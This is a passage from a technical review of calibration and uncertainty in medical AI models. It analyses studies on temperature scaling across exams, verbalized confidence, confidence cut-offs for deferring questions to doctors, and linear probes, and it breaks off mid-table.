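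| Procedure or operation | 44.3% | 68.6% | 63.1% | 71.5% |

All four models were less accurate on diagnosis and treatment questions, which keyword rules tend to count as severe, than on definitions. Accuracy was lower on diagnosis than on definitions by about 11 points for the smallest model, 13 points for OpenBioLLM-70B, a medically tuned model, and only 1 point for DeepSeek-R1-70B, which writes out its reasoning before answering. If confidence didn't fall to match, most of these models would make more confident errors on clinical questions than on definitions because they make more errors there.

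The researchers measured uncertainty mainly by running each question ten times with the options reshuffled and calculating how much the answers varied. This measure was also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on the harder question types. OpenBioLLM-70B was the most accurate of the ten models on procedure questions, but it had the worst calibration and discrimination on them among the seven models plotted.

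Faulty questions may partly explain the result for procedures. All ten models scored between 27% and 35% on the 130 speech-language pathology questions, close to guessing, although several scored above 80% in every other field in the less common group. Models of such different ability seldom do equally badly, so the questions or the answer key may be wrong. If many of those questions were about procedures, they would have lowered both accuracy and discrimination for that question type.

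Differences between specialties are also uncertain. In pediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B was more accurate than Llama-3.1-70B (88.6% compared with 84.8%) but less well calibrated. Each specialty had 145 questions, so that comparison depends on about 17 wrong answers from DeepSeek and 22 from Llama.

Neither specialty nor question type is a good stand-in for severity. Cardiology includes both cardiac arrest and harmless murmurs, and a diagnosis question may be about an itchy rash. The variation that Testoni and Calixto found is still a good reason to match on question type before attributing any difference to severity.

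### Confidence in the worst answers about radiology reports

One study combines confidence with a rating of how serious each error was. Shin, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, generated 2,000 questions that patients might ask about 200 real radiology reports. Three models (GPT-4o mini, Grok and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) answered each question twice, once with details such as the patient's age and once without, and rated their own confidence from 1 to 10. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then scored the 12,000 answers:

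- 3 for an accurate and comprehensive answer
- 2 for an ambiguous or incomplete one
- 1 for an inaccurate answer or a clinically significant error

The paper reports that 88.4% of answers with a score of 1 had a confidence of at least 8. This is the probability of high confidence given a severe error. Whether dangerous questions attract confident errors depends on the probability of a confident error given a dangerous question, which can be low even when the first probability is high. If a model made one severe error in 10,000 dangerous questions and was confident in it, the first probability would be 100% and the second 0.01%.

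The 88.4% also needs a baseline, because these models were confident in almost everything. For GPT-4o mini, 16.0% of all answers scored below 3 despite a confidence of at least 8. Such answers made up 16.1% of its high-confidence answers, so about 99% of all its answers must have had high confidence. The same calculation for the other two models gives:

| Model | All answers with confidence of 8 or more | Answers scored 1 with confidence of 8 or more |
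|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | about 99% | 106 of 113 (93.8%) |
| Grok | nearly 100% | 7 of 7 (100%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 97% | 16 of 26 (61.5%) |

So the worst-rated answers were no more likely than other answers to have high confidence, and for two of the models they were apparently less likely. For Claude, that could make low confidence a useful warning. But the paper's counts are inconsistent. The denominators above add up to 146, while the results table lists 131 answers with a score of 1, only 16 of them from Claude. If 16 is the right total for Claude, all of its worst answers may have had high confidence.

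Many of the worst-rated answers may not have been wrong. A panel of four radiology specialists reviewed a random sample of 1,200 answers, including 17 that Gemini had given a score of 1. The panel agreed with that score for 3 of them, raised 3 to a score of 2, and judged the other 11 accurate and comprehensive. The 88.4% therefore describes the models' confidence in answers that an AI judge rated lowest, and only some of these were dangerous. High stated confidence still gave patients almost no protection, since the correlation between confidence and score was at most 0.124 for any model.

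### Changing the clinical details

If numbers and conflicting symptoms make a question dangerous, confidence ought to respond to them. Hossain and colleagues altered 300 MedMCQA questions in six ways and recorded how the output of MedBayes-Lite, their calibration layer, changed:

| Change to the question | Fall in mean confidence | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Add an irrelevant detail | 0.051 | 37% |
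| Add a contradictory symptom | 0.033 | 34% |
| Remove key evidence | 0.015 | 19% |
| Remove a laboratory value | 0.006 | 16% |
| Alter a number | −0.001 | 14% |
| Make the evidence vague | 0.000 | 16% |

Altering a number raised mean confidence very slightly. Adding a contradictory symptom lowered it by 0.033, but adding an irrelevant detail lowered it by more, and removing key evidence lowered it by less than half as much. Confidence seems to have depended more on whether text was added than on the clinical importance of the change.

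A model's confidence can reasonably stay the same when a value in the question changes. If a potassium level goes from 3.8 to 6.8, the right answer may change, but a good model could be just as sure of the new one. However, Hossain and colleagues describe their altered values as clinically implausible, and an impossible blood pressure should make a model less sure of its answer. They count insensitivity to such changes as a limitation that matters for drug doses and laboratory results.

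The effect on answers is harder to interpret. MedBayes-Lite randomly switches off parts of the model during each run, so some answers may change even when the question doesn't. The table has no row for unaltered questions run a second time, which would show how many changes were due to chance. The layer had also reduced the models' confidence beforehand, so the original models might respond differently. And because the experiment doesn't compare dangerous questions with harmless ones, it supports one possible mechanism by which confident errors could concentrate on dangerous questions, but doesn't show that they do.

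### When the condition's label is wrong for the patient

Any version of the matched comparison requires identifying which questions are dangerous. A simple method is to give each disease a severity and apply it to every patient with that disease. The first version of MedSafe-Dx did roughly this, using severities from DDXPlus, a public dataset of synthetic patients with 49 possible conditions. When clinicians reviewed the models' answers, many of the answers that had been counted as failures looked reasonable to them.

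Cortico Health Technologies checked 150 cases against a reference based on the medical literature. Of the 142 cases that the reference could decide, the benchmark's label differed from the reference in 37, and in 25 of those the mismatch arose because the benchmark assigns one severity to each condition. One patient had anaemia, black stools and a prescription for a blood thinner. Black stools can mean bleeding in the gut, which a blood thinner makes more dangerous, but the patient was labelled "benign" because uncomplicated anaemia is benign. Labels could also overstate severity. A patient with laryngitis was labelled dangerous because the dataset's diagnosis program had suggested epiglottitis, a swelling that can block the airway, although the patient had no airway symptoms.

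Labels like these can hide a real difference. Suppose a model makes confident errors on 30% of dangerous questions and 10% of the others, and a quarter of the labels in each group are wrong at random. The measured rates would be

$$0.75\times30\%+0.25\times10\%=25\%\quad\text{and}\quad0.75\times10\%+0.25\times30\%=15\%,$$

so half of the difference would disappear. Wrong labels that follow a pattern can do more damage. If a model takes the bleeding patient for a case of simple anaemia, its error counts against the harmless group, and the dangerous group looks safer than it is.

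The current version of MedSafe-Dx uses rules to label cases as serious based on each patient's findings, so black stools make a case serious whatever the diagnosis. These labels matched the reference labels on 96.6% of 203 new cases. But two AI models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, wrote the reference labels, and both rank near the top of the benchmark. A clinician review is still in progress. The benchmark's developer, a clinical software company, acknowledges these limits.

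The new rules also set aside patients whose danger isn't clear from the summary, about a quarter of the adults in the dataset. In the audit, 27.0% of the models' answers on these cases were unsafe according to the reference, compared with 14.8% on the cases the benchmark kept. A comparison restricted to clearly labelled questions could therefore miss many of the errors it is meant to find.

Clinicians could instead rate the harm in each wrong answer, but they don't always agree either. In the radiology study, GPT-4o mini told a patient that there were "no serious fractures", although the report described four broken ribs. Three radiologists first scored this answer 2, 3 and 3. After reading Gemini's explanation of the error, all three changed their score to 1.

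## Whether a temperature fitted on one exam works on another

A developer may have an answer key for one exam but want to use the model on another. The simplest plan is to fit a temperature on the first exam and reuse it on the second. Temperature scaling adjusts only one number, so whether this works depends on which properties of the first exam determine that number.

### What the fitted temperature depends on

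The fitted temperature $T$ minimises the negative log-likelihood, which is the average of $-\log p$ for the right option. The slope of this loss with respect to $1/T$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial(1/T)}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(\sum_k p_{ik}z_{ik}-z_{i,y_i}\Bigr),$$

where $z_{ik}$ is the score of option $k$ on question $i$, $p_{ik}$ is its probability after scaling, and $y_i$ is the right option. The slope is zero at the minimum, so the fitted temperature satisfies

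$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i z_{i,y_i}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\sum_k p_{ik}z_{ik}.$$

The left side is the average score of the correct options, which depends on the answer key but not on the temperature. The right side is what that average would be if the scaled probabilities were accurate. When a model is overconfident, the right side usually starts out higher than the left. Raising the temperature shifts probability to lower-scoring options, which lowers the right side until the two are equal.

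Suppose the model's favourite option always scores $s$ and the other three score 0. The left side is then $s$ times the accuracy $a$, and the right side is $s$ times the confidence, so fitting makes confidence equal to accuracy. Solving for the temperature gives

$$T=\frac{s}{\ln\bigl(3a/(1-a)\bigr)}.$$

Both the scores and the accuracy in this formula come from the source exam. Here is an illustration in which the scores are the same on both exams but accuracy is 13 points lower on the target:

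| | Source exam | Target exam |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the favourite option | 3 | 3 |
| Accuracy | 56% | 43% |
| Confidence without scaling | 87% | 87% |
| Best temperature | 2.24 | 3.67 |
| Confidence at a temperature of 2.24 | 56% | 56% |
| Overconfidence gap at 2.24 | 0 points | 13 points |

The temperature fitted on the source exam still cuts the gap between confidence and accuracy on the target exam from 44 points to 13. The remaining gap is the drop in accuracy between the exams. A temperature of 3.67, fitted on the target exam, would lower confidence on the source exam to 43%. The model is right 56% of the time there, so it would be underconfident by 13 points.

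Real scores are less regular, and matching their averages doesn't always make confidence equal accuracy. For example, a model with the scores 4, 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier example might be right 56% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the other options. Its fitted temperature would be about 2.45, which gives a confidence of 52%. A small calibration error can therefore remain even on the exam used to fit the temperature.

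### Different best temperatures for English and Arabic questions

Mariya fitted a separate temperature to the Arabic questions of MedAraBench, with the same procedure of 20 random splits that gave the MedMCQA temperatures:

| Model | Dataset | Fitted temperature | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MedMCQA | 8.71 | 0.388 | 0.068 |
| | MedAraBench | 10.90 | 0.487 | 0.035 |
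| Jais-adapted-7B | MedMCQA | 3.40 | 0.244 | 0.042 |
| | MedAraBench | 5.70 | 0.308 | 0.042 |

Temperature scaling removed between 82% and 93% of the calibration error. The best temperature was clearly higher for the Arabic questions than for MedMCQA, since it varied little between splits (standard deviation at most 0.36). But Mariya never applied a MedMCQA temperature to the Arabic questions, so the table doesn't show how much the wrong temperature would worsen calibration.

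The formula for the simple case gives a rough estimate of that harm. For Qwen, a temperature of 8.71 would give a confidence of about 48% on the Arabic questions, about 5 points above its accuracy of 43%. The gap before scaling was 49 points. The same calculation for Jais gives a gap of about 4 points after scaling. These estimates assume that the top option leads by the same amount on every question and that every question has four options, though about a fifth of the Arabic ones have five.

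The fitted temperatures imply that Qwen's scores were closer together on the Arabic questions, which is why its estimated gap is much smaller than its 13-point fall in accuracy. In the simple case, the temperatures imply a lead of about 11.7 for the favourite option on MedMCQA and 8.9 on MedAraBench. Without scaling, both leads give more than 99.9% confidence, but at a temperature of 8.71 they give 56% and 48%. A model may therefore become less confident on a harder exam after scaling, even if its raw confidence hardly changes.

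Comparing temperatures can be misleading. Jais's rose by 68% between the datasets and Qwen's by 25%, but the estimated harm from using the wrong dataset's temperature is about the same for both models. Jais's accuracy is close to guessing, where the best temperature is very sensitive to accuracy. With the lead fixed, a fall in accuracy from 37% to 31% nearly doubles the temperature in the formula, and at 25% the temperature becomes infinite.

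### MedBayes-Lite on MedMCQA and MedQA

Hossain and colleagues report calibration after temperature scaling on both MedMCQA and MedQA, for the two small encoders trained on MedMCQA. MedBayes-Lite combines scaling with dropout averaging, which runs the model 15 times with random parts switched off and averages the probabilities. The table separates the two:

| Model | Correction | ECE on MedMCQA | ECE on MedQA | Drift |
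|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedBERT | None | 0.255 | 0.325 | +0.070 |
| | Dropout averaging | 0.087 | 0.171 | +0.084 |
| | Temperature scaling | 0.081 | 0.094 | +0.013 |
| | Both | 0.030 | 0.055 | +0.026 |
| BioBERT | None | 0.317 | 0.410 | +0.093 |
| | Dropout averaging | 0.163 | 0.253 | +0.090 |
| | Temperature scaling | 0.085 | 0.162 | +0.077 |
| | Both | 0.015 | 0.084 | +0.069 |

The drift of 0.026 differs from the printed errors by 0.001, presumably because of rounding. Another table in the paper gives slightly different errors for the combined method, such as 0.046 instead of 0.055 for PubMedBERT on MedQA.

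PubMedBERT's temperature was fitted on a "held-out calibration set", but the paper doesn't name the exam that set came from. If it came from MedMCQA alone, the result would be good evidence that temperatures can transfer, because PubMedBERT's error after scaling was only 0.013 higher on MedQA than on MedMCQA.

Hossain and colleagues may have taken a separate calibration set from each exam, judging by the number of questions they tested on. They used 3,683 MedMCQA questions, 500 fewer than the 4,183 in the development set, and 973 MedQA questions, 300 fewer than the 1,273 in the US test set. Setting aside 500 and 300 questions for calibration would explain both differences.

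Coverage also suggests that the temperature was higher on MedQA than on MedMCQA. At a cut-off of 0.7, PubMedBERT's coverage was 54.1% on both exams with no correction. With dropout averaging, it was 20.0% on MedMCQA and 20.1% on MedQA. Adding temperature scaling to the averaging reduced it to 10.0% on MedMCQA and 2.6% on MedQA. If the same temperature had been applied to both, coverage would probably have stayed closer. This isn't certain, because the highest confidence scores could be distributed differently on the two exams even though coverage at 0.7 was nearly the same before scaling.

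BioBERT's result is harder to reconcile with a temperature fitted on MedQA. It answered only about 28% of MedQA questions correctly, so a well-fitted temperature should have lowered its average confidence to about that level. An ECE of 0.162 implies its confidence still averaged about 44%. Either the temperature came from MedMCQA after all, or the search stopped too early. The paper describes a search of 50 iterations with a learning rate of 0.01. If each iteration covered 1% of the remaining distance to the best value, 50 of them would cover about 40%. An early stop would also help explain why scaling left an error of about 0.08 on MedMCQA itself. The code that Hossain and colleagues released should show which explanation is right.

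The scaling rows can't count as a test of transfer until someone checks. The rows for dropout averaging are less ambiguous, because averaging requires no calibration questions. Dropout averaging lowered the ECE by 0.15 to 0.17 for both models on both exams, so nearly all of the drift remained, and PubMedBERT's grew slightly. Like a fixed temperature applied to similar scores, it reduced overconfidence by about the same amount in each case and did not make up for the lower accuracy on MedQA.

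The paper's abstract describes the combined method as "roughly halving the calibration drift". The drift fell by nearly two thirds for PubMedBERT (from 0.070 to 0.026) but by only a quarter for BioBERT (from 0.093 to 0.069). After both corrections, BioBERT's error on MedQA was still more than five times its error on MedMCQA.

Drift alone is also a poor way to choose a correction, because a method that left an error of 0.30 on each exam would have no drift. For PubMedBERT, scaling alone had half the drift of the combined method but a higher error on both exams.

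### A temperature below 1 on chest X-rays

In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested transfer directly with two image networks that detect pneumothorax (air around the lung) and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) on chest X-rays. They trained the networks on CheXpert, a collection released by a Stanford group. They then fitted temperatures on 202 other CheXpert images and applied them unchanged to MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a different hospital system.

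| Network | Condition | Temperature | ECE on MIMIC-CXR, before and after | Confidence on wrong predictions, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Pneumothorax | 0.805 | 0.022, 0.028 | 0.833, 0.864 |
| | Pleural effusion | 0.746 | 0.181, 0.181 | 0.721, 0.764 |
| DenseNet-121 | Pneumothorax | 0.820 | 0.049, 0.046 | 0.791, 0.819 |
| | Pleural effusion | 0.764 | 0.100, 0.105 | 0.702, 0.741 |

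All four temperatures were below 1, which means the networks were underconfident on the 202 source images. On the target images, scaling barely changed the ECE but raised confidence on wrong predictions in every case. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reporting ECE alone can hide a change that matters for safety.

The failure to improve the ECE is better evidence against transfer than the rise in confidence on wrong predictions. Any temperature below 1 raises confidence on every prediction, right or wrong, so it would have done the same on CheXpert. For pleural effusion, ResNet-50 had an ECE of 0.181 on MIMIC-CXR, and the source temperature did not reduce it.

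The small calibration set may also have contributed, because with 202 images the fitted temperature can vary considerably by chance, especially for a rare condition such as pneumothorax. Zhang and colleagues had also used those images to choose the best version of each network. A network chosen this way tends to do better on those images than on new ones, which would lower the fitted temperature.

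A model that is badly overconfident on the source exam, as Qwen2.5-7B was on MedMCQA, would normally get a temperature above 1. On a harder exam, Qwen's temperature of 8.71 would still lower its confidence in wrong answers, but not by enough. The usual risk for these models is therefore that some overconfidence remains, rather than that calibration gets worse.

In one exception, Omar and colleagues found GPT-4o underconfident by about 11 points on licensing-exam questions when they asked it to divide its confidence among the options. A temperature fitted to those answers would probably be below 1, and using it on an exam where GPT-4o is overconfident would make its errors more confident, as with the X-rays. Newer models with high accuracy and small calibration errors may also have a best temperature close to 1, so it could be above 1 on one exam and below 1 on another.

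A temperature fitted on one exam can leave a model underconfident on an easier one. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B was about 20 points more accurate on MedQA than on MedMCQA. If its option scores are similar on both, a temperature fitted on MedMCQA would leave it underconfident on MedQA by about that much. The model would seem less reliable than it is, but it would not make more confident errors.

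### When a model states its confidence

A confidence that a model states in words has no option scores to divide. Sinhal, Sinhal and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction*, adapt temperature scaling by converting the stated confidence $c$ to log-odds, dividing by $T$ and converting back:

$$c'=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\ell/T}},\qquad \ell=\ln\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

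Temperature scaling lowers a stated confidence of 90% to 75% at a temperature of 2 and to about 55% at a temperature of 10, but no temperature can lower it below 50%. Dividing the scores of four answer options by the temperature instead can bring confidence down to 25%.

Sinhal and colleagues tested MedGemma-27b, Google's medical model for text and images, and Gemma-3-27b, the general model it is based on. The task was to sort images of colorectal tissue into nine types. MedGemma was right 41% of the time and Gemma-3 35%, but their stated confidence was usually between 70% and 95%. When the researchers fitted a temperature on about 8,000 images, the result for both models was 200, the highest value the search allowed. At that temperature, every confidence was within 2 percentage points of 50%.

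They then applied the same temperature to images from another group of patients:

| Model | Fall in accuracy | ECE after scaling, source | ECE after scaling, target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27b | 4.6 points | 0.106 | 0.152 |
| Gemma-3-27b | 4.8 points | 0.146 | 0.193 |

The error rose by almost exactly as much as accuracy fell, as in the illustration with fixed scores. These are real measurements, but the two changes match because the temperature was so high that confidence could hardly vary. Sinhal and colleagues draw no conclusion about calibration from this match.

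The same limit would apply to some of the exam results. Qwen2.5-7B was right on 48% of the MedMCQA questions for which it stated a confidence. If nearly all of its stated confidences were above 50%, even an infinite temperature would leave it slightly overconfident, which wouldn't happen with a model that is right 90% of the time.

Adding a second number, which shifts all the log-odds up or down, removes the limit. It brought MedGemma's source error down to 0.010, but the model's Brier score, a squared error, was then no better than if every image had been given the model's average accuracy as its confidence. A correction that does little more than set confidence to the source accuracy will be wrong on a new exam by roughly the change in accuracy.

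The study also includes a ResNet-18 network trained on tissue images. The temperature fitted on the source images was only 1.12, and using it on images from new patients reduced the ECE only from 0.058 to 0.054. The source images came from the same tissue slides as the training images, and the network classified 99.7% of them correctly, compared with 91.1% of the images from new patients. The network was therefore barely overconfident on the source images, which left little for the temperature to correct. A similar failure could occur if a temperature is fitted on exam questions that a model saw in training, because its accuracy on them would be too high and the fitted temperature too low.

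### From general text to multiple-choice questions

*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of transfer for language models. It tested four open models with seven or eight billion parameters. The source was Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, and the target was a pool of 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MedMCQA, MMLU and two sets of school science questions.

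| Model | ECE without scaling | Scaled, Alpaca as source | Scaled, same pool as source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

The last column comes from a separate test with 2,000 questions. Fitting the temperature on Alpaca made calibration worse for two models and better for the other two, OLMo and Mistral. It worked about as well for OLMo as fitting on the target pool, but corrected less than a quarter of Mistral's error. The paper describes temperature scaling as inherently dependent on the dataset, which fits the average result but not OLMo's.

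The table probably overstates how hard it is to transfer a temperature between two medical exams. Alpaca isn't a multiple-choice dataset, so the test changed the task as well as the subject. Results for MedMCQA alone would be more useful, but the paper combines it with the other three datasets. The paper also doesn't list the fitted temperatures, so it isn't clear whether Llama's calibration got worse because a temperature below 1 increased its overconfidence or because a very high one made it underconfident.

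Jin and colleagues propose changing the model during training instead. Their bilevel method, CALM, has two linked steps. The inner step trains the model to give the right answers in its training data. The outer step adjusts a multiplier and a shift for each token's score so that the model's probabilities are more spread out on held-out questions. This step doesn't use the answers to those questions, which the researchers hope will keep it from fitting one dataset too closely.

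With Alpaca as the source, CALM had a lower ECE than the uncorrected model in all four cases (0.105, 0.038, 0.088 and 0.082, in the order of the table). Its ECE was also lower than with the transferred temperature for every model except OLMo. But Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%, a large loss, whereas temperature scaling leaves accuracy unchanged. The results for Llama and Mistral also varied noticeably between training runs.

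When questions from the target pool were available, ordinary temperature scaling had a lower error than CALM for all four models. For Llama, the error was 0.022 with scaling and 0.175 with CALM. A developer who can get labelled questions from the target exam would therefore do better to refit the temperature than to retrain the model with CALM.

### Calibrating on more than one dataset

In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) compared more ways of preparing image models for a change of dataset. They trained 420 models on eight tasks, one of which used the same two chest X-ray collections as Zhang and colleagues. For single models, the most effective strategy was to add a small number of unrelated images, such as pictures of textures, to the calibration set.

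This presumably works because none of the classes is a correct label for a picture of a texture, so the fit favours less confident predictions. That is consistent with Roschewitz and colleagues' finding that better calibration after a shift often came with worse calibration on the original data. For a medical exam model, lower confidence would help if the target exam is harder than the source, but would probably add to the underconfidence if the target is easier, as MedQA was for Qwen2.5-7B.

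They also found that changes to the training loss were unnecessary when a model was calibrated afterwards, whereas Jin and colleagues got better results from CALM, a training-time method, than from a transferred temperature. Both findings can hold, because the image models kept the same task and classes after the shift, while the language models went from following general instructions to answering multiple-choice questions. Both studies found that encouraging spread-out probabilities during training could improve calibration on new data without a later correction.

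Another option is to fit a single temperature on several exams at once, but the result is a compromise between them. In the earlier illustration, the model's accuracy on an equal mix of the two exams would be 49.5%, and the fitted temperature would set its confidence to 49.5% on every question. The model would then be underconfident by 6.5 points on one exam and overconfident by the same amount on the other. Its calibration would still look perfect on the mixture, so a study that pools exams should also report each one separately.

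Yu and colleagues (2022) instead fit a temperature for each of several source datasets, or domains, and train a second model to predict the temperature for a new one. Roschewitz and colleagues point out that this requires several labelled domains that resemble the shifts that will occur in use, which they consider highly impractical. This may be more practical for medical exams, since several large sets with answer keys already exist. But with only a handful of exams, the second model would have few examples from which to learn how temperature depends on features such as question length. The specialties within MedMCQA would provide more examples, though all from a similar kind of exam.

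### What a direct test would require

None of these studies clearly fits a temperature on one medical text exam and tests it on another. The experiment would be easy to run, because temperature scaling requires only the option scores and the answer key. A researcher could run one model on MedMCQA and MedQA, fit a temperature on half of each exam, and apply both temperatures to the other half of each. Reporting accuracy and mean confidence in all four cases would show how much of the remaining calibration error comes from using the other exam's temperature.

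An even easier way to extend Mariya's comparison would be to divide Qwen's Arabic scores by 8.71 instead of 10.90. If the scores are saved, this would test the estimated 5-point gap without running the model again.

The results would also help developers decide how many target questions to label. In the simple case above, fitting a temperature on the target exam makes confidence equal to accuracy on the calibration questions. With 100 questions and a true accuracy of 43%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 5 points, so the fitted confidence could easily be off by 5 points and occasionally by 10. Refitting would almost always improve on a source temperature that leaves confidence off by 13 points, but would improve on one that leaves it off by 5 only about two times in three. With 400 questions, the standard error falls to about 2.5 points, and refitting would improve on the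 source temperature with the 5-point error about 95% of the time.

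## Whether cut-offs and coverage guarantees carry over

Refitting the temperature on a new exam can make average confidence match accuracy again. But a confidence cut-off, below which the model defers a question to a doctor, also requires wrong answers to have lower confidence than right ones.

### Why a temperature can't improve the ranking

Take the simple case again, in which the model's favourite option scores $s$ and the other three score 0. The confidence at temperature $T$ is

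$$p=\frac{1}{1+3e^{-s/T}},$$

which reaches 0.8 when $s$ is at least $T\ln 12$, or about $2.5T$. Doubling the temperature therefore doubles the lead an answer needs to pass the cut-off. Here are four invented answers:

| Answer | Lead $s$ | Confidence at $T=1$ | Confidence at $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 6 | 0.993 | 0.870 |
| Right | 5 | 0.980 | 0.802 |
| Right | 4 | 0.948 | 0.711 |
| Wrong | 3 | 0.870 | 0.599 |

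At a temperature of 1, all four answers pass a cut-off of 0.8. At a temperature of 2, two pass, and one of them is wrong. That wrong answer has the highest confidence at every temperature, so a developer who keeps raising the temperature will exclude both right answers before excluding it. A stricter cut-off on the original confidences would have the same effect.

With real scores, the temperature can slightly change how questions rank by confidence, because the top option's probability depends on all the other scores and not just on its lead over the runner-up. When Hossain and colleagues applied temperature scaling to PubMedBERT and BioBERT, the models' error rate, averaged over every level of coverage, changed by at most 0.006 on either MedMCQA or MedQA.

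The quality of the ranking therefore limits what any cut-off can do. Qwen2.5-7B's AUROC was 0.734 on MedMCQA and 0.646 on the Arabic questions of MedAraBench. Mariya also reports how often Qwen was wrong when it answered only its most confident questions:

| Share of questions answered | Error rate, MedMCQA | Error rate, MedAraBench |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 43.9% | 57.0% |
| 80% | 38.6% | 53.7% |
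| 60% | 30.8% | 49.3% |
| 40% | 21.7% | 44.3% |
| 20% | 9.8% | 35.4% |

If a 20% error rate is acceptable, Qwen could answer a little under 40% of the MedMCQA questions. On the Arabic set, the error rate would be far above 20% even for the most confident fifth of its answers.

Fitting a separate temperature on each dataset shows this but doesn't change it. In the one split for which Mariya lists the scaled confidences, 12% of Qwen's MedMCQA answers had a confidence above 0.8, and 92% of those were right. No Arabic answer reached 0.8, although more than half had been above 0.99 before scaling. Scaling removed the false certainty but couldn't identify a group of Arabic answers that deserved a confidence of 0.8.

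### What deferral costs

The MedBayes-Lite layer nearly eliminated harmful confident errors on MedQA, but it did so by deferring almost every question:

| Model | Measure on MedQA | Uncorrected | With MedBayes-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedBERT | Harmful confident errors at 0.8 | 21.3% | 0.2% |
| | Coverage at 0.7 | 54.1% | 2.6% |
| | Selective accuracy at 0.7 | 43.7% | 53.9% |
| | Error rate averaged over all coverage levels | 0.539 | 0.554 |
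| BioBERT | Harmful confident errors at 0.8 | 21.7% | 0.0% |
| | Coverage at 0.7 | 48.6% | 0.2% |
| | Selective accuracy at 0.7 | 28.8% | 14.3% |
| | Error rate averaged over all coverage levels | 0.724 | 0.720 |

The harmful-error rate appears to be a share of all questions, in which case it can't be higher than coverage. PubMedBERT answered 2.6% of the questions at a cut-off of 0.7 and must have answered no more than that at 0.8, so its harmful-error rate had to be low however poor its answers were. BioBERT answered about two of the 973 questions in each run. One right answer out of seven over the three runs would produce both of its printed figures, so its selective accuracy of 14.3% is very weak evidence of how well the model performs.

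The last row for each model shows that the ranking barely changed. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge this, and report no significant difference from the uncorrected model in three of four tests and a slightly worse ranking in the fourth. On MedMCQA, PubMedBERT's selective accuracy rose from 57.1% to 81.8%, but its coverage fell from 54.1% to 10.0%. The two risk-coverage curves (error rate plotted against coverage) are nearly the same, so raising the cut-off on the uncorrected model until it answered 10% of the questions would have given about the same accuracy.

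The researchers also report that the layer deferred 97% to 99% of wrong answers, compared with about 55% without it. However, a system can reach a high rate just by answering few questions. A program that deferred questions at random would defer 90% of the wrong answers if it answered 10% of the questions, and 97.4% if it answered 2.6%.

Suppose again that a wrong answer is five times as bad as having to ask a doctor. Here is what happens with 1,000 MedQA questions at PubMedBERT's rates, counting each question sent to a doctor as 1:

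| Policy | Questions sent to a doctor | Wrong answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected model | 459 | 305 | 1,984 |
| With MedBayes-Lite | 974 | 12 | 1,034 |
| No model | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

MedBayes-Lite nearly halves the cost, but the cost is still slightly higher than with no model. On MedMCQA, where the accepted answers were more accurate, the same calculation gives a cost of about 990, 1% lower than with no model.

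A method that adds information can improve the ranking. In tests on PubMedQA by Hossain and colleagues, a deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained copies of a model, produced the best ranking. The copies don't all make the same mistakes, so disagreement among them can be a sign of a wrong answer.

### Cut-offs for a mixture of datasets

The problem predates today's chat models. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, trained BERT-base, a small encoder, to find answers in Wikipedia passages from the SQuAD dataset. They tested it on equal mixtures of questions from SQuAD and another dataset, such as one based on news articles. When the model gave an answer a probability of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on the other datasets. A single cut-off therefore let through too many answers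 to the unfamiliar questions.

Using a separate temperature for each dataset could help, because a higher one for the unfamiliar questions would move their answers down the confidence ranking, but this requires knowing which dataset each question came from. A single temperature for the whole mixture wouldn't help, because it would leave the ranking almost unchanged.

Kamath and colleagues instead trained a second model to predict whether the first model's answer was right, using the first model's five highest probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. Its training questions came from SQuAD and one outside dataset, which was never the one used in the test. With accuracy on the answered questions held at 80%, this system answered 56.1% of the questions, compared with 48.2% for a cut-off on the first model's probability. A perfect ranking of the questions would have allowed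 it to answer 74.9%.

Passage length was a useful clue, and coverage fell to 51.7% without it. Question length could be a similar clue in a mixture of MedQA and MedMCQA, because MedQA questions are much longer. But the second model would have to learn what length indicates separately for each language model. A long question would be a warning sign for PubMedBERT, which did worse on MedQA, but a good sign for Qwen2.5-7B, which did better.

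The advantage also nearly disappeared when all the test questions came from a single dataset. So this method is promising for a service that receives several kinds of question, but not for a developer moving a model from MedMCQA to MedQA.

### Probes trained on MedQA

A confidence score can also come from a language model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers it computes as it reads text. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of those numbers to predict whether a statement is true. If a model represents medical truth the same way on every exam, a probe trained on one exam should work on another.

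Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tested this on four open models with two to eight billion parameters. They paired each of 500 MedQA questions once with its right answer and once with a wrong option. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rewrote every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's everyday language, a clinical note and internet slang. The researchers asked each model whether the answer in each pair was medically correct, and the probe used the model's hidden state from just before the reply.

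The researchers trained the probes on the textbook versions of 400 questions and tested them on the other 100, where the average AUROC was 0.775. This AUROC measures how well a probe ranks right answers above wrong ones that the researchers supplied, so it isn't directly comparable with the AUROC of a model's confidence in its own answers. It fell by different amounts depending on what changed:

| Change | Average fall in AUROC |
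|---|---|
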